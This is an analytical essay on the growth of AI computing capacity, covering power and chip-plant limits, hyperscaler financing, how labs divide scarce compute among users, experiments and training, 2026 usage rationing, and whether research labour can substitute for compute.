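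AI grew faster than the grid because it started with a small share of data centre power. At the end of 2023, AI data centres in North America had about 3 gigawatts of capacity, roughly 8% of the total for all data centres. Epoch AI estimated in a 2024 study that total US capacity might grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030. If other uses took 60 gigawatts, 30 would be left for AI, a tenfold increase, while the total would only slightly more than double. With both power and logic wafers, AI could expand for several years by taking a larger share of an existing industry, but once it accounts for most of that industry, its growth depends on new plants.

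A developer can also avoid the queue for a grid connection by getting power directly from a plant next door. Amazon bought a campus in Pennsylvania beside a 2.5-gigawatt nuclear plant, with a contract for up to 960 megawatts. Two utilities challenged the deal and tried to limit Amazon to the 300 megawatts it was already buying, arguing that Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs. Few such sites exist. Only about 27 American power plants exceed 2.5 gigawatts, and long-term contracts probably already cover much of their output.

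The main obstacle to adding power generation is time. Epoch AI expected the equipment needed to power a training run in 2030 to cost about 40% as much as the chips, which would not deter a company that can afford the chips. A developer could add large amounts of gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to. Large American plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Permits can add to the delay, and federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018. A company that needs more power next year therefore faces a hard limit, which it might have avoided by ordering in 2023.

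### Why bigger projects take longer

Until about 2020, a developer could rent enough chips for a frontier model within days. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how the wait has lengthened as spending on chips has grown.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
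| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that the lead time for a new model, from planning to release, grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. This would postpone new models only a little by itself, but it has a larger effect by slowing investment. Nobody knows what a thousand times more compute will earn, so investors prefer to pay for a moderate expansion and see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next one. The longer each expansion takes, the longer they wait before committing more money.

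Epoch AI estimated how lengthening lead times would affect OpenAI, which owned or rented about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and had been increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have $1 trillion worth around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that to about 2035. A simpler calculation, which assumes that each 2.2-fold expansion takes a year plus the lead time that has built up since the start, gives nearly the same date.

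| Expansion | Stock of compute afterwards | Extra wait | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $33 billion | 0.3 years | 0.3 years |
| 2nd | $73 billion | 0.7 years | 1.0 years |
| 3rd | $160 billion | 1.0 years | 2.1 years |
| 4th | $351 billion | 1.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 5th | $773 billion | 1.7 years | 5.1 years |

The total delay is sensitive to how much lead times lengthen with each tenfold increase. Epoch AI allows that they might lengthen by only four months, which would cut the total delay to under two years. It also notes that better forecasts of what AI will earn would let investors commit sooner, and that a government could pay for everything at once, as in the Manhattan Project.

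So far the slowdown hasn't appeared in developers' spending. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year by late 2026 and Anthropic's fourfold, both faster than the 2.2-fold in the essay. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page. At least one big project has apparently sped up too. The essay projected that Meta's Hyperion campus would pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030. By November 2026, Epoch AI expected the campus to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, which would probably need at least 1.5 gigawatts.

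The last row of the ladder may still matter, because it gives the investment of a single developer and all developers share the same chip plants. The largest technology companies together planned to invest around $700 billion in 2026, well above the level at which Epoch AI thought new plants would become necessary. Each company can still buy chips or put up a building fairly quickly, but the industry has to wait years for new chip plants.

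### How fast the world's compute is growing

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026, it estimated growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Both figures describe the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. The newer one falls below the older interval mainly because it starts in a later year, not because growth suddenly weakened during 2026.

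Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's sales barely grew between the spring and the end of 2022, from about 71,000 H100-equivalents a quarter to 77,000. ChatGPT came out that November, as the H100 was just reaching customers, and demand for chips surged. By its estimates, Nvidia and Google together added about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 a year later, nearly six times as many. In the third quarter of 2024 they added 1,015,000, which was 2.6 times as many as a year earlier.

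A trend line includes the surge if it begins in 2022 but not if it begins in 2024. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth multiplies sales by 6 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 37.5, which averages about 3.3-fold a year (the cube root of 37.5). The real fit also includes the slow quarters of 2022, so this calculation shouldn't match it so closely, but it explains how the trend can be 3.3-fold a year when sales grew at that rate in few of the years.

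Other estimates differ because they measure the stock of chips in use. After a surge, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while, because it started small. In the made-up example below, sales follow the same pattern, growing sixfold in the first year and 2.5-fold in each of the next two.

| Year | Sales | Growth in sales | Stock at year end | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
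| 2 | 600 | 6× | 700 | 7× |
| 3 | 1,500 | 2.5× | 2,200 | 3.1× |
| 4 | 3,750 | 2.5× | 5,950 | 2.7× |

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of chips tripled in 2025 while sales grew 2.7-fold, and the raw capacity of the world's chips then grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026. Its longer series puts growth in Nvidia's installed computing power at 2.3-fold a year since 2019, but that series covers only one company and includes years before the boom.

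Growth of 2.5-fold a year is the better guide to the future, because a surge like the one in 2023 has happened only once and started from a low base. At that rate sales would grow 39-fold in four years, compared with 119-fold if they grew 3.3-fold a year. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

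### Paying for it

The companies that run the largest cloud data centres, known as hyperscalers, pay for much of the expansion. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together invested $95 billion in their 2020 financial years and about $490 billion in the twelve months to May 2026, according to FactSet (2026). Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4% of US output in early 2026, twice its share before the boom.

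Epoch AI compared the capital spending of those five companies with their operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before any investment. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, spending grew about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though starting the fit at a different point shifts that date by about a quarter either way. On these trends, Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow, and Microsoft's wouldn't until 2028.

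A company can keep investing after crossing that line. All five remain profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its working life, and all five can borrow or sell shares. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet recently raised $85 billion in equity and that Amazon sold bonds. But the companies have less spare cash than before. Amazon's free cash flow, what remains after investment, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026). Further growth depends more on whether lenders and shareholders expect the investment to pay off.

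Compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year, which is almost exactly the 1.7-fold annual growth in spending multiplied by the 1.49-fold annual growth in the computing power a dollar buys. The same multiplication shows roughly how fast compute would grow if spending grew more slowly. The last column compares the pace of growth on a log scale.

| Growth in spending per year | Growth in new compute per year | Pace compared with now |
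|---|---|---|
| 70%, as recently | 2.5× | 100% |
| 23%, in line with cash flow | 1.8× | 65% |
| 14%, analysts' path from 2026 to 2028 | 1.7× | 57% |
| None | 1.5× | 43% |

If spending grew only as fast as cash flow, the growth of compute would slow by about a third. This estimate is rough because capital spending also pays for buildings and ordinary cloud services, and other companies buy chips too. A shortage can also raise prices, so extra spending buys fewer chips than the table implies.

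The 14% row comes from estimates that FactSet collected, which put the five companies' spending at more than $690 billion in 2026 and more than $900 billion in 2028. Such forecasts have been unreliable. Wall Street's consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Epoch AI concluded in an August 2026 case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier compute. That seems right for a company whose revenue is growing as fast as Anthropic's, but less certain for the cloud companies that borrow to build ahead of demand.

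### An early forecast of slowdown

People have predicted the end of this growth before. In *AI and Compute*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) argued that the growth of training compute couldn't last and might already be slowing, because training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models caused data congestion between processors. They thought developers would almost certainly not overcome all three problems well enough to sustain the previous decade's growth. They expected researchers to turn to better algorithms and more specialised systems, and advised governments to prioritise talent over computing power.

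The forecast of a slowdown had some basis, since CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* also describes the compute of the largest models as growing more slowly at the start of the 2020s. But it proved wrong almost immediately. By Lohn and Musser's figures, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a landmark model of 2012, or 5.3-fold growth a year. Since 2020, growth has been about fivefold a year.

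Costs rose as expected, but so did the willingness to pay, because the models began to earn money. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that frontier developers' revenue was growing about threefold a year. Chip supply was limited, but manufacturers could expand it. TSMC's packaging capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years, and there were plenty of logic wafers to divert from other customers. Engineers also learned to manage far larger clusters. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s in 2024, and by 2025 the largest Nvidia clusters had more than 100,000 chips.

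Lohn and Musser identified real constraints, and high costs and scarce chips still hinder developers. Their mistake was to predict how much these constraints would ease based on demand in 2021, before ChatGPT showed how much people would pay for AI. Forecasts that extend today's spending could err in the opposite direction, because they assume that investors will stay as willing to spend as they are in 2026.

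### Can the growth last until 2030?

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year to the end of the decade. It estimated the largest training run that each possible limit would allow, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
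|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency, the minimum time needed for each update to a model's parameters, is the least familiar of these limits. Each update must finish before the next one starts, and within an update, signals must pass through the model's layers in order. More chips let the model process more text per update, but past a certain point extra text adds little. Latency therefore caps how much a training run can do in a few months, however many chips a developer owns. The cap is so high that developers are unlikely to reach it this decade.

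Epoch AI expected electric power to be the first limit on the size of training runs. The cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, leaving it at about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. That is slightly more than Epoch AI thought one campus could get, so a developer would have to spread the run over several sites.

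A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projected that the largest training runs of 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP. That is half the earlier figure, a difference of about half a year at these growth rates. The later report also treated data as less of a constraint. Developers might use up the public supply of human-written text before 2030, but they can also train on images, video and model-generated text. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model from an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems, which the model turned into trillions of tokens of practice. This method needs less human-written text but more compute, so it makes progress more dependent on the supply of chips.

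The data from 2026 mostly support the earlier study on power. The largest sites are already close to a gigawatt, the bottom of the study's range for 2030. If the record for a single site's power capacity kept doubling every ten months, it would reach 6 gigawatts in early 2029. But the study was probably wrong about which shortage would come first. The memory makers sold out, whereas if power had been the tightest limit in 2025 and 2026, chips would have piled up and demand for memory would have eased. A lack of power can still delay a particular site, and it may become the main limit as AI uses up its room to grow within the existing grid.

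Whether a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP remains feasible depends largely on how long a developer is willing to train. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the 8-bit precision Epoch AI assumed. At 40% of that rate, a 300-day run needs about 9.6 million H100-equivalents, a little over six times the capacity of Colossus 2. A 100-day run needs 29 million.

Hyperion's planned 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028 imply that the single-site record will now double about every 11 months, compared with every seven months in the recent past. If that pace continues, one site could support the 300-day run by spring 2029 and the 100-day run by autumn 2030. So the 2024 figure still looks possible, with little room for delay. The 300-day run is also unattractive because, as *AI in 2030* points out, a model in training for most of a year risks falling behind one that starts later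 with better methods and chips. Developers might do better to train across several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra.

The total supply of AI chips sets another limit, which training could reach sooner. In 2025, a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing power while it lasted. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI guessed that the best-supplied company might control a third of AI capacity and devote 80% of it to a single run, or about 26% of the total. The share would grow from 2.5% to 26% in a little under three and a half years, around the end of 2028. After that, training compute could grow no faster than the supply of chips, at 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, which is 57% of the present pace on a log scale. A company that needs most of its chips to serve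 customers would reach the limit earlier.

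## How scarce compute is divided between users, experiments and training

A laboratory that can't get more chips has to divide the ones it has among paying users, experiments and the next training run. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, with 50,000 serving users, 45,000 running experiments and 5,000 training a new model. If demand from users grows by 20%, serving all of it takes another 10,000 chips. Taking them from experiments would leave 22% fewer chips for experiments. Cancelling the training run would free only half the chips needed. The laboratory could also turn the extra users away and continue its research as before.

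In practice, the trade-off between serving users and doing research isn't quite one for one. Lennart Heim, who formerly led compute research at the think tank RAND, points out in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* that use peaks when most people are awake, while training runs continuously. Laboratories can therefore use some chips for research at night. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run the laboratories' models for their own cloud customers, and a laboratory may be unable to reassign those chips to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

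### What the research budget buys

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and $1.8 billion on inference. About 10% of the R&D money went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest is usually described as experiments, though it also covers generating training data, basic research and unreleased models.

The $5 billion estimate is based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, but the accounts spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and so counted $2 billion for research compute. If the cost was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share spent on final training runs would fall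 from 9.6% to 8%.

GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of OpenAI's spending on final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give a cost of roughly $400 million. The highest values give $1.2 billion, which is less than a quarter of R&D spending.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared this spending with the estimated cost of training the companies' released models.

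| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

A developer behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can see which ideas worked for the leaders or train on their models' output. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally. MiniMax's training share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the calculation still counts the research behind them.

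These are shares of spending. The shares of FLOP are probably more even, because chips running experiments spend more time idle, between jobs or after a failure. If chips did twice as much arithmetic per hour in final runs as in experiments, the 9.6% of spending that OpenAI put into final runs would account for about 18% of the FLOP.

Even so, a laboratory can protect its next big model for a long time. If it lost half its R&D compute, it could still train that model at full size by cutting the rest of its R&D compute use by 56%. The size of the final run is also partly a choice. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each GPT generation, but used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. A shortage is therefore likely to reduce experiments first, and the effect on progress depends on how much those experiments contribute to better algorithms.

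Users have taken a growing share of total compute. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last row of the table below applies that split to OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion. Epoch AI based the Anthropic figures on press reports of the company's finances.

| Company and year | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
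|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |

By these figures, OpenAI's spending on inference rose about 4.5-fold in a year, while its R&D spending rose about 1.6-fold. Two thirds of the extra money went to serving users. Research got more compute than before, but much less than it would have under the old split.

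AI companies' researchers now make heavy use of finished models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. This use requires inference compute, which competes with experiments for the same chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that a leading company will eventually put 35% of its compute into experiments, 20% into generating training data and only 5–10% into running its AI researchers. If agent use kept doubling monthly, it could soon exceed that 5–10% share.

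### How fast the world's chips can write

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens a second the world could produce with the chips it had at the end of 2025. The calculation assumes that all 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which had about 40% of the world's AI computing power, ran a single model, Kimi K2.6. This is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025. It has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

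A model handles a request in two stages. During prefill it reads the whole prompt at once, and during decoding it writes the answer one token at a time. In both stages the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory before they can calculate anything. Kimi's parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and a rack of 72 GB200 chips can fetch 576 terabytes a second, so fetching them all takes about 0.87 milliseconds.

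Prefill needs only one such fetch for thousands of tokens. The arithmetic for an 8,000-token prompt takes about 1 millisecond per user, so with hundreds of users it takes far longer than the fetch, and prefill is limited by computing speed. Decoding needs a new fetch for every token. For a 1,000-token answer, these fetches take 868 milliseconds however many users share the rack, plus about half a millisecond per user to reread the model's stored record of that user's text. The arithmetic takes less time than these memory reads, so memory bandwidth limits decoding speed.

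Providers can overlap the stages, working on some users' prompts while the memory is busy with other users' answers. The time for a batch of B users is then whichever is larger, the total arithmetic or the total data movement:

t = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

| Users at once | Arithmetic | Data movement | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 |
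| 400 | 600 ms | 1,069 ms | 374,000 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 1,869 ms | 667,000 |

Up to 869 simultaneous users, each new user makes better use of the same fetches of the model's weights from memory. Beyond that, the rack has no spare computing capacity, and extra users only slow everyone's answers. Providers can also get more out of each fetch by having a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check them in a single pass.

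Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design, and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. That lowers the estimate for a GB200 rack from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. At this rate, the world's 27,000 GB200 racks could generate 10.8 billion tokens a second. The 21,000 faster GB300 racks bring the total to about 20 billion, though longer prompts sharply reduce that total.

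| Prompt and answer length | Kind of use | World output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 tokens | General | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 tokens | Typical coding agent | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 tokens | Long agent session | 500 million |

The bottom row matters most for AI that does long tasks, and it is probably too pessimistic because Epoch AI treated every request as new. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes a benchmark built from real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, so the length in the bottom row is realistic. But agents keep resending text that the chips have already processed, and in the benchmark's illustrative session 93% of the input came from storage. Reusing it avoids most of the prefill, although the chips still have to hold that text in memory and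 reread it for every token they write.

### Is demand outrunning supply?

Epoch AI projected that inference capacity would grow about 3.4-fold a year, while its proxies for demand were growing about tenfold. If these figures are right, the ratio of demand to capacity would rise about 2.9-fold a year. How soon that causes a shortage depends on how close demand was to capacity at the start.

By one count, the world's traffic is about 5 billion tokens a second, including prompts. If these were all short requests, about 560 million of the tokens would be output, less than 3% of the 20 billion that the chips could generate. At the projected growth rates, demand would take more than three years to catch up with supply. The actual spare capacity was smaller, because laboratories use half or more of their chips for R&D, and Epoch AI guesses that a frontier model like GPT-5.5 is significantly larger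 than Kimi. Still, total traffic is weak evidence of a shortage in 2026.

Demand from coding agents could exceed existing computing capacity. Apple reportedly lets some engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, including around a million output tokens per employee per day. Epoch AI applied these rates to all the software engineers who use AI daily, perhaps 47% of 30 million, and estimated that they would use 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. With the longest prompts, existing capacity could meet the low estimate, but the high estimate is eight times that capacity.

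This range is very wide, and its inputs are unreliable. Apple's figure is a spending limit, which few engineers may reach, and two rich technology companies are a poor guide to everyone else. The size of the models handling the traffic is also unclear. If most of the growth comes from small models, ten times the tokens need far less than ten times the compute. Prices also changed over the period, so some of the growth reflects cheaper tokens.

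The gap between demand and capacity looks narrower for agents. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales and an index of inference performance that the capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, much faster than raw compute. If demand kept growing tenfold a year, it would still outpace that capacity by a factor of 2.2 a year. Faster memory and better serving software probably explain much of the difference from raw compute. Neither necessarily helps a laboratory run more training experiments, so the shortage may ease for users but not for research.

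### Rationing in 2026

In late March 2026, some of Claude's heaviest users were reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that sessions would use up their allowance faster during peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools, including the agent OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Several weeks earlier, the head of Claude Code had said that a default setting for the model's thinking was now lower. OpenAI began closing its video generator Sora as weekly users of its coding agent Codex reached four million.

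Executives described the same shortage. Albergotti's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (2026) reports that people at several frontier laboratories privately worried that they hadn't spent enough on compute. Some hadn't foreseen the surge in demand, and others had failed to secure power, chips or data-centre leases in time. Only months before, people had been talking about an AI bubble. Parekh's *AI* quotes a New York Times report in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that rapid growth had greatly increased the company's need for computing power. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) judges that even record capital spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet full demand.

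Some of these measures would make sense even without a shortage. Heim explains that a subscriber who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much but pays the same monthly fee. Blocking OpenClaw from flat-rate plans could therefore have been a way for Anthropic to stop losing money on those users. Limits that tighten at peak hours are harder to explain that way, because a token brings in at least as much money then as at other times. These limits suggest that Anthropic was running out of chips at busy times. Heim thinks companies prefer limits to higher prices because limits let everyone keep using the product.

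According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% by May. Researchers and product teams rent the same chips, so a higher price raises the cost of running experiments as much as the cost of answering users.

It is harder to show that research was short of compute. Albergotti says that OpenAI closed Sora to free compute for other purposes, but these could have been either serving Codex customers or running experiments. The best argument is an inference from Anthropic's usage limits. The company was spending about 60% of its compute budget on R&D in 2025, and it could have relaxed the limits the next spring if many of those chips had been idle. It didn't, which suggests that its researchers had good uses for them. But heavy subscribers bring in no extra revenue, so Anthropic loses little by turning them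 away, and it might have kept the chips for experiments that were only moderately useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists the division of laboratories' R&D spending as one of the biggest unknowns in judging whether AI progress will become self-reinforcing.

### Can the leaders outbid everyone else?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only about 20–30% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If most chips were in use elsewhere, the leading laboratories could in principle end their shortage by outbidding the current users. Epoch AI's later estimates cover five laboratories.

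| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five laboratories together had 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation. The 16 million figure assumes that chips enter use three months after they are sold. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running and the five laboratories had about half. The remaining chips served smaller developers, open models, advertising and recommendation systems, and other kinds of AI.

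The leading AI companies have been spending much more to secure compute. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on it in 2026, about three times its 2025 bill. Anthropic reportedly spent around $3 billion in the first quarter, was on course for $6 billion in the second, and spent nearly $10 billion in the third. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Anthropic also committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon.

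Lenders have been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt funding a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for Google's TPUs alone. Broadcom, which profits from selling the TPUs, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion had no such guarantee and paid 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion.

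Chips arrive more slowly than these sums suggest, though. The TPU racks arrive in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, and Amazon aimed to bring only one of its promised gigawatts online in 2026. To get compute sooner, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100-hour, compared with a going rate of about $2 in 2024. The true price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI still suspects a large premium.

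The counterargument holds for a single rich laboratory, for which the shortage mostly means higher prices and delays, but it is weaker for the industry as a whole. Anthropic's deal moved chips from one frontier developer to another without adding any, and a small developer facing the same rental prices has no comparable way to get more chips.

AI companies can also gain only so much compute by outbidding others. Epoch AI imagines OpenAI and Anthropic starting with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupling their stock every year while the world's stock triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to late 2026, their share would reach 40% after about 1.6 years and 80% after about 3.2. For the two companies to keep quadrupling their compute after that, the industry would have to more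 than double its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

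## Whether better research can make up for missing compute

A laboratory that can't get more chips can still hire researchers and let AI systems do more of the research. A chip shortage will slow progress only a little if these added researchers and AI systems can learn as much from fewer experiments. Otherwise, they will have to wait for the same machines, like the surplus researchers in the imaginary laboratory with 1,200 chips.

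AI may soon make research labour extremely plentiful. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model writes about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that AI systems match expert researchers, cost no more to run than today's models, and use all of OpenAI's chips, with none left for paying customers. Even 1% of 20 million is 200,000, far more than the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ.

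### A formula for research effort

Economists often describe the trade-off between two inputs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is the compute available for research, L is research labour, γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to K^γ × L^(1−γ).

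Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weights, and the laboratory then multiplies its labour by ten with no more compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponents become −1, so research effort rises to 1/(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 1.8. The table gives the results for other elasticities. The last column shows how much research effort would rise if the laboratory then got 10% more compute.

| Elasticity | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour | Gain from 10% more compute |
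|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× | No ceiling | 2% |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | No ceiling | 5% |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | About 30× | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× | 9% |
| Near 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× | 10% |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, extra labour cannot raise research effort past a ceiling set by the available compute, and compute limits research more as labour grows. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, 10% more compute adds about 5% to research effort before the new researchers arrive and about 9% afterwards. If the elasticity is above 1, compute gradually matters less as labour grows.

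### One set of data, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to measure this elasticity at frontier laboratories. They assembled 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek, from 2014 to 2024. If laboratories choose the cheapest mix of inputs, then

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

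where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The elasticity is the slope of the line that relates compute per researcher to the relative price of labour. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and labour good substitutes.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of full-size training runs that the research compute could support, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about frontier models as those models grow. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

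The same facts can support both answers, as a hypothetical laboratory with a constant staff shows. Over several years, compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratory increases both its research compute and its largest training run 400-fold. Measured in raw compute, use rose 400-fold after a tenfold fall in price, an elasticity of 2.6. But a full-size experiment now takes 400 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 40 times as much relative to wages. The laboratory still runs as many of these experiments per researcher as before, which suggests that it has found no substitute for them and that the elasticity is zero.

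The worst fault in the data affects the estimate near zero. Laboratories don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every laboratory in every year. The number of full-size experiments therefore never changes, and the regression uses training compute to explain a quantity calculated from training compute. Changes in headcount also affect the result, but much of it comes from the assumption. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

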